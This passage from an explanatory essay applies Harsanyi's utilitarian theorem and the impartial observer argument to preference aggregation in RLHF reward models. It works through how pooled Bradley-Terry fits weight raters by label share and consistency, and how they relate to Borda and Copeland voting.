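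½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1).

Since W(0, 0) is zero, W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1). The same reasoning works for any other pair of replies, so social utility is always the sum of a part for Ada and a part for Ben.

The last step is to show that each part is proportional to the person's own utility. Ada's utility of 0.25 for the secular reply means she is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of the religious reply and a 75% chance of the practical one. If Ben gets the practical reply either way, he is indifferent too. The two prospects must then tie in the social ranking, so W(0.25, 0) = 0.25 × W(1, 0). If we call W(1, 0) Ada's weight and W(0, 1) Ben's, social utility is Ada's weight times her utility plus Ben's weight times his.

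### Objections to the conditions

Critics have attacked the three conditions because all of this follows from them. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys their objections before defending Harsanyi on another point.

Someone who values equality for its own sake can reject the tie between the two coin flips. "Apart" always leaves one person with their favourite reply and the other with their least favourite, whereas "together" always treats them alike. Neither Ada nor Ben cares about this difference, but an egalitarian thinks the social ranking should reflect it.

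The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the independence axiom to the social ranking. Suppose there is only one dose of a medicine, and it would be equally good to give it to Ada or to Ben. Independence implies that tossing a coin for the dose is no better than giving it to Ada, even though the coin toss gives Ben a chance.

The third condition can also give a bad result when people disagree about the facts. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a machine-learning paper on combining several people's goals, points out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose the religious reply gives Ada 1 and Ben 0, the secular reply gives Ada 0 and Ben 1, and a compromise reply gives them 0.7 each. A developer proposes to test the first two replies on a group of users and give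 everyone whichever proves more comforting. Ada is 90% sure that the religious reply will win, and Ben is 90% sure that the secular one will. Each expects 0.9 from the test, so both prefer it to the compromise, but they agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds. The test will give them a total of 1 whichever reply wins, and the compromise would give them 1.4.

### The weights remain open

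Suppose the chatbot must give Ada and Ben the same reply. We can add up their original utilities with different weights:

| Ben's scale | Ada's weight | Ben's weight | Religious | Secular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Multiplied by ten | 1 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

In the second row, Ben's utilities are ten times as large and his weight is a tenth of what it was, so the totals are the same. The unit of his scale is arbitrary, so a weight of 1 or 0.1 has no meaning by itself. In the third row, the social ranking itself changes, and the religious reply now comes first. Both rankings satisfy all three of Harsanyi's conditions.

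Because units are arbitrary, we can always build the weights into the scales and write the social ranking as a plain sum. Rescaling doesn't make the ranking utilitarian. D'Aspremont and Mongin report Sen's objection that the weights depend on which utility functions we started with, whereas a utilitarian fixes the weights in advance. They get equal weights by adding anonymity, which is fair only if Ada's and Ben's numbers are already in the same unit.

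Philosophers have disagreed about how the theorem relates to interpersonal comparisons, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk recount. John Broome thought that the theorem presupposes these comparisons. Richard Jeffrey thought that we could derive them from it by starting with a social ranking we judge fair and working backwards to the weights. More recently, Jacob Nebel has argued that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. Harsanyi himself thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if they had made comparisons, just as a rational gambler must act as if they had assigned probabilities. This seems right, but two people can both be rational and act on different weights.

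*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that the theorem does restrict the weights in one way, since the same weights must apply in every situation. Under Harsanyi's conditions, a developer could follow the InstructGPT researchers' suggestion about minority groups only by holding that raters from a minority group have more at stake in texts that affect that group. The developer would then adjust those raters' utilities and keep their weights the same.

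### The impartial observer

Harsanyi made his other argument first, in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (Harsanyi, 1953), a two-page article without symbols. He observed that a rich person who praises the economic system that made them rich may only be expressing self-interest. If they chose a system without knowing their place in it, and had an equal chance of every place, their choice would be a moral judgment.

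With n people, the observer has a 1/n chance of being each of them. A rational observer maximises expected utility, which in this case is

(1/n) × (utility as person 1 + … + utility as person n).

So the observer ranks social arrangements by average utility. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but reached a different conclusion, because his observers choose by the maximin principle instead of using probabilities.

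William Vickrey had published the same basic idea in 1945. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, compares the two versions. Vickrey's observer does not know which income they will receive but keeps their own tastes. This yields the average of everyone's utilities only if everyone has the same attitude to risk, and people plainly don't. Harsanyi changed the thought experiment in a footnote to his 1955 paper so that the observer takes on the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. In his version, an atheist who imagines receiving the religious reply in Ada's place has to imagine having her faith and upbringing, because imagining it as an atheist would teach them little about her.

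### Extended preferences

Such an observer needs preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different situation. Economists call these extended preferences. They resemble Arrow's extended sympathy, but Arrow needed only a ranking, while Harsanyi also needs preferences between gambles.

Harsanyi required the observer to respect each person's own preferences. Between being Ada with the religious reply and being Ada with the secular one, the observer must prefer whichever Ada prefers, and the same goes for gambles between replies. The observer's utility for being Ada with a given reply is therefore Ada's own utility for that reply multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The constants don't affect the ranking of replies, but the multipliers act as weights on each person's utility.

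Two observers can both respect Ada's and Ben's preferences and still rank the replies differently, even if both are impartial in Harsanyi's sense, with an equal chance of being either person. Suppose the first observer gives being Ada a utility of 2 with the practical reply and 6 with her favourite, and gives being Ben 1 and 9 respectively. Ada's multiplier is then 4 and Ben's is 8, and the expected utility is 3.9 for the religious reply and 6 for the secular one. If the second observer swaps the ranges, so that Ada's runs from 1 to 9 and Ben's from 2 to 6, the religious reply has an expected utility of 5.7 and the secular reply 4.5.

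Mongin shows that Harsanyi's argument can prevent this only if it also assumes that all observers have the same extended preferences. Without that assumption, there are as many utilitarian formulas as there are observers.

He also questions the assumption of equal chances. Not knowing who you are does not imply that you are equally likely to be anyone, and statisticians have long disputed the general principle that ignorance implies equal probabilities. If observers can hold their own probabilities, and we add some conditions that link their preferences, each observer's weights are no longer arbitrary but are usually unequal.

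Prasanta Pattanaik raised a related problem. The risk the observer faces is about which person they will be. If an observer lets Ben's gains count double, they may think that they are twice as likely to be Ben or that his gains are twice as large. Both explanations lead to the same choices between replies. In *Extending the Original Position*, Hammond (2013) responds by letting the observer also choose the probability of becoming each person. An observer who would accept a worse reply for a higher chance of being Ben shows how good they think it is to be him. Hammond uses these choices to derive a unique social ranking, along with comparisons of both levels and gains. But the comparisons still come from the observer, so they don't give two observers a reason to agree.

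### The similarity postulate

Harsanyi thought that observers would agree if they knew enough psychology. In his encyclopedia entry, he writes person i's utility as V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ). Aᵢ is the person's position, including their resources, and Rᵢ lists the personal characteristics, shaped by genes, education and experience, that explain their tastes. V represents the laws of psychology and is the same for everyone. Ada and Ben react differently to the religious reply because their R differs, and anyone who knew V and both lists could work out how much each would gain.

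This rests on what he called the similarity postulate, the assumption that other people's basic psychological reactions are much the same as our own once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on. He accepted that nobody can test it, but he thought it arbitrary to assume hidden differences. He added that we rely on the same postulate when we take other people to be conscious at all. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone can be certain that Ben feels grief without knowing whether it is as strong as Ada's.

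Harsanyi admitted that our knowledge of V is poor and we are likely to make mistakes about people from other cultures. His hardest case was people who claim to love an obscure kind of abstract art that did not move him. He could find no way to tell whether they enjoyed it greatly or were deceiving themselves. A secular person judging how much a religious reply comforts Ada may be in much the same position.

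Mongin raises the more basic objection that a prediction about satisfaction isn't a preference. Suppose a rich banker with expensive tastes and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker both know all the laws of psychology. They will agree about how satisfied each of them is, but the banker may still prefer to be the shoemaker while the shoemaker prefers to be the banker. This objection seems decisive against deriving shared extended preferences from the similarity postulate. It doesn't affect the claim that the amounts of satisfaction are objective, but if they are, we can add them up directly without an observer.

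### Do expected-utility numbers measure welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, but Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent how people rank gambles and need not be proportional to welfare.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives Ada and Ben 4 units of welfare each, and another gives Ada 9 and Ben 0. The second policy has more total welfare (9 against 8), but the first has more total utility (√4 + √4 = 4 against √9 + √0 = 3). A social ranking that adds these utilities satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions, yet it gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism.

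The same square root makes people cautious about their own welfare. Ada would take 4 units of welfare for certain over a 50% chance of 9, although the gamble has the higher expected welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Harsanyi's theorem links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. Bernoulli's hypothesis is that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it has more expected welfare. If this is true, utility is proportional to welfare, apart from an arbitrary zero, and utilitarianism follows. The hypothesis is hard to believe at first sight, because it implies that staking all your welfare on a fair double-or-nothing bet is never worse for you than declining.

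Harsanyi replied that the risks people take show how much things matter to them. Someone who risks their life to escape a country that bars them from university must want an education very badly. He also accused Sen of using terminology that amounts to "carefully disguising the fact that we are utilitarians". Greaves concedes that Harsanyi's reply misses Sen's point, but argues that the point has little content.

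She compares "well-being" with "big". It is clear which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't determine whether "twice as big" means twice the width, twice the area of each face or twice the volume. Similarly, she suggests, the way people used "well-being" before the 1940s determined which lives were better for people but left open how to measure the differences. Harsanyi chose one permissible measure and proved that, on that measure, a weighted form of utilitarianism is true. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup" because there was no earlier, more exact utilitarianism that he had failed to prove.

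The strength of this defence depends on whether any other measure is better justified. Greaves finds few alternatives, and thinks the main ones depend on doubtful assumptions about pleasure and the brain. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe one that doesn't depend on those assumptions. We ask people whether exchanging one outcome for another would be a bigger improvement than some other exchange, and build a scale from their answers. If people can answer such questions consistently, without thinking about gambles, then Sen has the independent measure he needs, which may or may not match Harsanyi's.

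Greaves's defence covers only measurement within a single life. She accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, so even if she is right, the exchange rate between Ada's utility and Ben's is still unsettled.

### Testing the arguments on pooled labels

What Harsanyi's arguments imply for pooled labels is an inference from his premises and not a published result.

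The utilities the theorem adds come from choices between gambles, but raters choose between answers they can read in full. If Ben always chooses the reply he prefers, his labels show only that he ranks the secular reply first, the religious one second and the practical one third. Those labels would be the same whether his utility for the religious reply was 0.1 or 0.9. With equal weights, the religious reply totals 1.1 or 1.9 respectively, while the secular reply totals 1.25 in both cases. So the best reply depends on a number the labels don't contain. To estimate it, the developer could ask Ben whether he would rather have the religious reply for certain or a coin flip between the secular and practical ones.

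A pooled reward model can also break the stronger form of Harsanyi's third condition, even when all the raters agree. Suppose two raters both have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for replies A, B and C. They label each pair equally often and always pick the reply with the higher utility. Such consistent labels push the gaps between the fitted scores towards infinity, so the developer adds a penalty on large scores. A beats B as often as B beats C, so B's score falls halfway between the other two. A language model that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time then has a higher expected score than one that always gives B. Both raters would prefer the second model, which gives them an average utility of 0.9 instead of 0.6. Developers choose between gambles like these because a language model draws its replies at random.

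When the raters disagree, the theorem may offer no guidance. The proof used outcomes in which Ada gets one reply and Ben gets another, but a pooled reward model gives a reply the same score for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem still holds without such outcomes but that the weights are no longer unique. If the religious and secular replies are the only options, Ada always wants a higher chance of the religious one and Ben a lower chance. They never agree on a change in the odds, so a social ranking can put either reply first without violating a unanimous preference.

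The impartial observer is also a poor model of pooling. The observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, averages people's gains, whereas a pooled reward model predicts a randomly drawn rater's choice. Suppose an observer judges that Ada would gain 6 from getting the religious reply instead of the secular one, Cleo would gain 2 and Ben would lose 9. The total is −1, so the observer picks the secular reply, even though two thirds of the labels favour the religious one.

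If Ada supplies ten times as many labels as Ben, a pooled fit treats her as ten times as likely to be the person drawn, whereas Harsanyi's observer is equally likely to be either. The observer should also have a chance of being any user, not only one of about 40 contractors. Harsanyi excluded irrational and antisocial preferences from the observer's calculation, as Gandjour (2024) points out in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, but a developer who pools raw labels includes whatever preferences the raters have.

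### Noise and similarity

Treating disagreement as random error around one shared utility resembles a strong form of the similarity postulate. Harsanyi's function V depends on both the position and the person's characteristics, whereas a pooled score depends only on the answer, as if everyone had the same characteristics.

The similarity holds for questions on which raters want the same thing. If everyone wants a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, Ada's label is good evidence about what would satisfy Ben, even though some raters misread the problem. Harsanyi says that comparisons between people would pose no problem if everyone had the same utility function, because each person could then consult their own.

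It fails where tastes or values differ, because the similarity postulate applies only after we have allowed for those differences. Harsanyi's example of misusing the postulate is a person who hates seafood and judges a fish lover's dinner by their own disgust. A developer who pools labels without recording who gave them cannot allow for such differences. The reward model is then fitted as if Ben's consistent preference for the secular reply were a mistake by someone with Ada's preferences.

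The two assumptions also differ in whether we can test them. No observation could refute the similarity postulate, since it concerns hidden differences in how strongly people feel. But a developer who keeps raters' identities can easily check whether disagreement is noise. If it is noise and the raters are equally careful, Ben's choices over many similar prompts should split in about the same proportions as everyone else's. If he chooses the secular reply every time while the group splits evenly, he isn't misperceiving a quality that all the raters value.

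A reward model that took the rater's characteristics as an input would come closer to Harsanyi's V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ). It could learn that religious raters tend to choose one reply and secular raters another. But its score gaps would still reflect how reliably each kind of rater chooses, and the similarity postulate is no reason to treat reliability as a measure of satisfaction.

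## How a pooled reward model weights strength of preference

A label records which answer a rater chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. Strength of preference still affects a pooled reward model, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger. A rater who strongly prefers the secular reply should pick it nearly every time, while a rater who only slightly prefers it should pick it just over half the time. From this assumption, we can work out how much each rater's strength of preference counts.

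### Strength and consistency

Suppose rater i gets Δᵢ more utility from answer A than from answer B, so that Δᵢ is negative if the rater prefers B. In the usual model, the rater chooses A with probability

s(bᵢΔᵢ),

where s is the logistic function and bᵢ is the rater's choice consistency. A rater with a consistency of zero chooses by coin toss, and a rater with a very high consistency almost always picks the answer they prefer. Liu and colleagues describe this as a common way to model differences between raters. Some researchers also let consistency vary with the type of prompt or with the rater's demographic characteristics.

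The labels depend only on the product vᵢ = bᵢΔᵢ, which we can call the rater's expressed strength. A rater with a utility difference of 2 and a consistency of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and so does a rater with a utility difference of 1 and a consistency of 2. More labels would not help us tell them apart, because caring twice as much has the same effect on every label as choosing twice as consistently.

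Suppose Ada prefers the religious reply and Ben the secular one, each by a utility difference of 1, and they label the pair equally often. Ada's consistency is 3 and Ben's is 0.5, so Ada chooses the religious reply 95.3% of the time and Ben chooses it 37.8% of the time. The religious reply's pooled win rate is therefore 0.665, and the reward model scores it 0.69 higher than the secular reply, although the two preferences are equally strong. Ada may be more consistent only because she reads more carefully than Ben. Pooled labels cannot show whether consistent choosers also tend to care more.

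A developer who records raters' identities can estimate each person's consistency. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models in which rater u chooses item i over item j with probability s(γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the items' scores, shared by all raters, and γᵤ is the rater's consistency. These models give less weight to erratic raters. But they assume that everyone is judging the same quality, so they treat a rater who reliably disagrees with the shared scores as a bad judge. If γᵤ cannot be negative, the best estimate for such a rater is zero, which removes their influence.

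### The weights for two answers

Let wᵢ be rater i's share of the labels, with all the shares adding up to 1. In a large dataset, the share of labels that favour A is the average of the raters' choice probabilities, weighted by wᵢ. As before, the best fit reproduces this share, so the score gap r between A and B satisfies

s(r) = w₁s(v₁) + … + wₙs(vₙ).

The inverse of the logistic function is the logit, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The gap is therefore the logit of the right-hand side.

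To find out how much one rater's strength counts, we increase vᵢ slightly and see how far r moves. Differentiating both sides gives s′(r)·dr = wᵢs′(vᵢ)·dvᵢ, so

dr/dvᵢ = wᵢs′(vᵢ)/s′(r).

The denominator is the same for everyone, so raters differ only in wᵢs′(vᵢ), their label share times the slope of the logistic function at their expressed strength. The slope is 0.25 at 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.0066 at 5. For raters with equal label shares, a small increase in strength at 5 therefore moves the score about one thirty-eighth as far as the same increase at 0. A rater at 5 already chooses their favourite 99.3% of the time, so extra strength can hardly change their labels.

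When everyone is close to indifferent, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, s(t) ≈ ½ + t/4, and the formula becomes

r ≈ w₁b₁Δ₁ + … + wₙbₙΔₙ.

This is a weighted sum of utility differences, like the one in Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem does not specify the weights, but pooling sets each rater's weight to their share of the labels times their consistency.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a closer approximation that includes disagreement:

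s(r) ≈ s(v̄) + ½s″(v̄)·Var(v).

Here v̄ is the average expressed strength and Var(v) is the variance of that strength across raters. The second derivative s″ has the opposite sign to v̄, so the correction moves the win rate towards one half and can move it past that point. Two groups of raters with the same average can therefore produce different scores if one group is more divided.

### A minority with strong preferences

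Suppose 60 raters mildly prefer A, with an expressed strength of 0.5, and 40 raters prefer B more strongly, with an expressed strength of −2. All 100 supply the same number of labels. The majority choose A 62.2% of the time and the minority choose it 11.9% of the time, so A's win rate is

0.6 × 0.622 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.421.

The minority's answer gets the higher score. The approximation with the variance term works well here. The average expressed strength is −0.5 and the variance is 1.5, so the approximation gives 0.378 + 0.043 = 0.421.

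If everyone becomes ten times as consistent and their utilities stay the same, the majority choose A 99.3% of the time, the minority almost never do, and A's win rate rises to 0.596. The majority's answer now gets the higher score, even though each minority rater still cares four times as much as each majority rater.

We can see why by measuring how far each rater moves the win rate from one half, which is wᵢ(s(vᵢ) − ½). The fourth column of the table shows this amount for one minority rater divided by the amount for one majority rater.

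| Everyone's consistency | Majority choose A | Minority choose B | Influence of a minority rater relative to a majority rater | A's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| × 0.1 | 51.2% | 55.0% | 3.99 | 0.488 |
| × 1 | 62.2% | 88.1% | 3.11 | 0.421 |
| × 3 | 81.8% | 99.8% | 1.57 | 0.492 |
| × 10 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 1.01 | 0.596 |

The ratio is close to 4, the true ratio of preference strengths, when raters are very noisy, and falls toward 1, as in an ordinary vote, as they become more consistent. There are 1.5 times as many majority raters as minority raters, so B wins as long as the ratio is above 1.5, which holds until everyone is about 3.2 times as consistent as in the original example.

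More careful raters can make a reward model less sensitive to strength of preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that a voting rule gets no information about that strength when people always report the option they prefer, but gets some from random Bradley-Terry choices. A developer who trains raters until they choose the same option every time removes that information.

Optimisation magnifies the reversal. The score gap is −0.32 in the original example and +0.39 in the consistent version. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and τ is 0.1, the trained model gives A 4% of the time in the original example and 98% in the consistent version.

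A small group also has limited influence however much it cares, because s(vᵢ) never exceeds 1. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the students who need the grant benefit enormously from hearing about it. Suppose 80% of users have an expressed strength of −1 for the grant information. Even if the other 20% always choose it, its win rate is only 0.8 × 0.269 + 0.2 = 0.415, and it can't be higher even if missing the information would keep those students out of college.

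### Label shares as weights

A rater's influence scales with their share of the labels, however strong or weak their preference. In the example with 60 majority and 40 minority raters, suppose each majority rater labels the pair 25 times and each minority rater labels it 10 times. The majority then supply 79% of the labels, and A's win rate rises from 0.421 to 0.517. A developer who treats these labels as a random sample of opinion counts each majority rater two and a half times as much as each minority rater.

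Unequal shares can arise unintentionally because some contractors work longer hours and some groups never join the pool. They can also arise from differences in ranking length. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons and a ranking of four yields six, so the longer one counts six times as much unless the developer averages the loss within each ranking.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe pooling as a lottery. They assume that each rater's utility is a linear function of an answer's features, that the model meets the same mix of questions in training and in use, and that it chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to their scores. Under these assumptions, the model has the same average effect on everyone's utility as drawing a rater for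 each question and letting that rater choose. A rater's chance of being drawn is their label share on that question. In the original example, drawing one of the 100 raters this way would produce A 42.1% of the time. The model departs from the lottery when developers optimise harder, because with a small τ it gives the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

The same paper derives a formula for the effect of giving one rater more weight. For two answers, moving a small share ε of the total weight to rater i changes the gap by about

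ε(s(vᵢ) − s(r))/s′(r).

The effect of an extra label on the score depends on how far the rater's choices differ from what the model already predicts. In the original example, the effect is +0.83ε for a majority rater and −1.24ε for a minority rater, so an extra label from the minority moves the score further on average. The effects cancel across the pool, since 60 × 0.83 equals 40 × 1.24 apart from rounding. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the effects on total welfare also cancel on average at the pooled solution. For the label shares to maximise total welfare, however, a small shift of weight to any single source of labels would have to leave welfare unchanged. Pooling doesn't ensure this, so some changes to the shares may raise total welfare.

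Raters can also increase their influence by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who slightly prefers A, and would honestly choose it 62% of the time, can choose it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their model, expressing a stronger preference always helps the rater, so a rater can gain by going beyond any finite exaggeration. This incentive disappears only when everyone chooses their favourite every time. Pooling then amounts to counting votes, with each rater's vote weighted by their share of the labels.

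### Ranking many answers

With three or more answers, a reward model often cannot reproduce the win rate of every pair. In the earlier circle of preferences, for example, each reply beats one of the others with two thirds of the labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* shows that no set of scores fits a circle with these win rates. Each reply's score would have to exceed the score of the reply it beats by ln 2, so the differences around the circle would add up to 3 ln 2, but they must add up to zero. Shirali and colleagues also prove that a mixture of different people's Bradley-Terry choices does not generally follow a single Bradley-Terry model. When no scores fit every pair, the fitted scores are a compromise between pairs that follows a voting rule.

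Suppose the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same distribution D, collects unlimited labels and lets the model give each answer any score. Write P(y over z) for the share of labels that favour y over z. The average of P(y over z), with z drawn from D, is y's Borda score, the chance that y wins against a random alternative. We can prove in three steps that the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda scores:

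1. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) does not reduce the loss. Setting the slope to zero gives: average of s(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z), where both averages are over z drawn from D.
2. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is a function of r(y) that we can call f, where f(t) is the average of s(t − r(z)).
3. Raising t raises every term in f(t), so f is strictly increasing. Since the Borda score of y equals f(r(y)) for every answer, a higher Borda score always goes with a higher fitted score.

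Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work on pairwise comparisons predates Bradley and Terry's. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the ranking result for reward models that lack information about who gave each label. Their proof allows for a penalty on large scores, which adds another increasing term to the left-hand side but doesn't change the ranking.

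If raters always choose the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda score is the share of alternatives that a rater places below it, averaged over raters. As in the Borda count, a rater's preference for one answer over another therefore counts according to how many of the sampled answers the rater places between them. If Ben ranks the secular reply first and the religious reply second out of ten, his preference between them counts very little, even if the religious reply would distress him and he finds the other eight only slightly worse than that one.

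In one of their simulations, answers lie on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer at position a gives everyone utility a if a is below 0.8. Above that point, half the population gets 2a and the other half gets nothing, so the average is still a. An answer at 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than an answer at 0.7. But half the population ranks it near the top and the other half at the bottom, so it wins 50% of its comparisons, while the answer at 0.7 wins 80%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

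If raters choose noisily and are nearly indifferent between all the answers, the straight-line approximation applies to every comparison. The Borda ranking then matches the ranking by total utility, weighted by label share and consistency. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another case, in which pooling ranks the answers by average utility. It requires each answer's utility to be its average plus random variation that is independent across answers and has the same well-behaved distribution for each. Neither case allows for an answer that some people love and others hate competing with answers that everyone finds acceptable.

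### Which alternatives the raters compare

Borda scores depend on D, the distribution of alternatives. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

With a consistency of 1, answer 2 beats answer 1 in 50.2% of comparisons. Against answer 3, answer 1 wins 57.5% of the time and answer 2 only 52.0%. If answers 1 and 2 are equally common among the sampled alternatives, answer 2 gets the highest score when answer 3 makes up 2% of them, but answer 1 overtakes it when answer 3 makes up 4%. The top answer changes even though nobody's utilities do, and collecting more labels would not remove the effect.

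Consistency also affects the ranking here. When all three answers are equally common, answer 1 comes first at a consistency of 1 and answer 2 at 0.5. As in the example with 60 and 40 raters, noisier choices bring the ranking closer to the order of the averages.

The researchers tested how common this sensitivity is using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the response options as the alternatives and estimated the utilities from how often people chose each one. In 306 questions, or 20%, changing how often the options were sampled could alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could alter the top choice. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. The test suggests that the effect can occur without carefully chosen numbers, although survey options are not chatbot answers and how often people pick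 an option is a rough guide to its utility.

Adding a near-copy of a reply has a similar effect. A pooled model scores the three replies in the circle equally. Suppose the language model generates a second practical reply that differs from the first only in wording. If raters choose between the two versions at random and compare every pair of replies equally often, the secular reply scores about 0.34 higher than the religious one, because the secular reply beats both versions of the practical reply and the religious reply loses to both.

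*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit does not protect against such copies and proposes giving less weight to answers that resemble others. If each practical reply gets half the usual weight, the three-way tie returns. The developer must still choose how to measure resemblance, and Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the chosen measure.

### Taking majority votes first

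Halpern and colleagues report that developers of prominent systems commonly collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, and that this changes the voting rule. Every win rate between two answers becomes 1 or 0, so an answer's share of comparisons won becomes its share of majority contests won. Ranking answers by this share is Copeland's rule. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that earlier researchers obtained the same rule by using the majority's choices as weights in the Bradley-Terry loss.

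Suppose three raters rank the replies, from best to worst, as secular, religious, practical, and two rank them religious, practical, secular. Each rater always chooses the reply they prefer and labels every pair equally often. The religious reply wins 40% of its comparisons with the secular reply and all of its comparisons with the practical one, an average of 70%. The secular reply wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. The ordinary pooled fit therefore scores the religious reply highest, about 0.31 above the secular one. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting, the secular reply wins both of its contests and ranks first.

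The vote removes the effect of strength of preference only if the developer counts people rather than labels. In the example with 60 and 40 raters, a majority of people prefer A but a majority of labels favour B. If the developer asks each person many times, works out which answer each one prefers and then counts people, A wins regardless of how strongly the minority prefers B. If the developer counts labels without recording who gave them, B wins given a large enough sample. The minority's stronger preference still decides the result, and the vote turns a 58% majority of labels into a unanimous result for B.

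Most datasets fall between these cases because they have only a few labels per pair. A majority vote among three labels from randomly drawn raters favours A with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is A's original win rate. With p = 0.421 this is 0.383, so the vote moves the win rate only slightly further from one half. With one label per pair, as was usual in the InstructGPT data, a vote leaves the win rate unchanged.

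### When answers share parameters

The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. Real reward models calculate every score from one set of parameters, so changing one answer's score also changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate this restriction with three answers whose single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them only in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, so it can never put the middle answer first.

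The restriction can even make a reward model reject an answer that everyone prefers. We can turn the construction of Ge and colleagues into an example with two features, length and warmth, measured relative to reply C:

| | Length | Warmth | Utility for 60 raters (length + warmth) | Utility for 40 raters (−length) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Reply B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
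| Reply C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone always chooses the reply they prefer, each pair splits 60 to 40 in favour of the longer reply. The best-fitting scores are 0.54, 0.27 and 0, which a linear model reproduces by giving length a weight of 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero. A reply with a length of −0.1 and a warmth of 0.2 is slightly shorter and warmer than C. Every rater prefers it to C by 0.1, but the model scores it 0.027 lower. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the training data include labels on that pair, as long as the two replies are similar enough.

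The cause is again the loss of information about strength. Because B is also warmer than C, the 60 raters prefer B to C twice as strongly as they prefer A to B, but the votes split 60 to 40 on both pairs. If all the raters had a consistency of 1, B would beat C 64% of the time and A would beat B only 55%. The model could then learn that warmth matters and would rank the new reply above C.

Taking majority votes first does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only the majority's choices can always respect unanimous preferences. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that moderately more flexible models can also fail, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with limits on their parameters. These theorems show that failures are possible, not that they are frequent in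 large reward models. Nasipuri and colleagues offer some evidence from real labels. On a dataset that records who gave each label, their alternative linear method reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

Shared parameters also add their own weighting. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between raters limits how large the scores can grow, so the model has something like a budget to divide between features. Comparisons that are common in the data, or between answers with very different features, have the most influence on this division. A rater's strength of preference therefore counts for more on matters that appear often in the sampled pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that a linear model respects unanimous preferences in an idealised dataset where feature differences are all the same size and spread equally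 in all directions, although it can still overrule majorities.

At the other extreme, a model with no features that distinguish two answers must give them the same score, so no preference between them counts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* finds that adding features reduces this loss but exposes more cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single score can fit. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and chatbot comparisons, the overall fit was often best with an intermediate number of features.

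## Whether consistent choosing is a sign of strong preference

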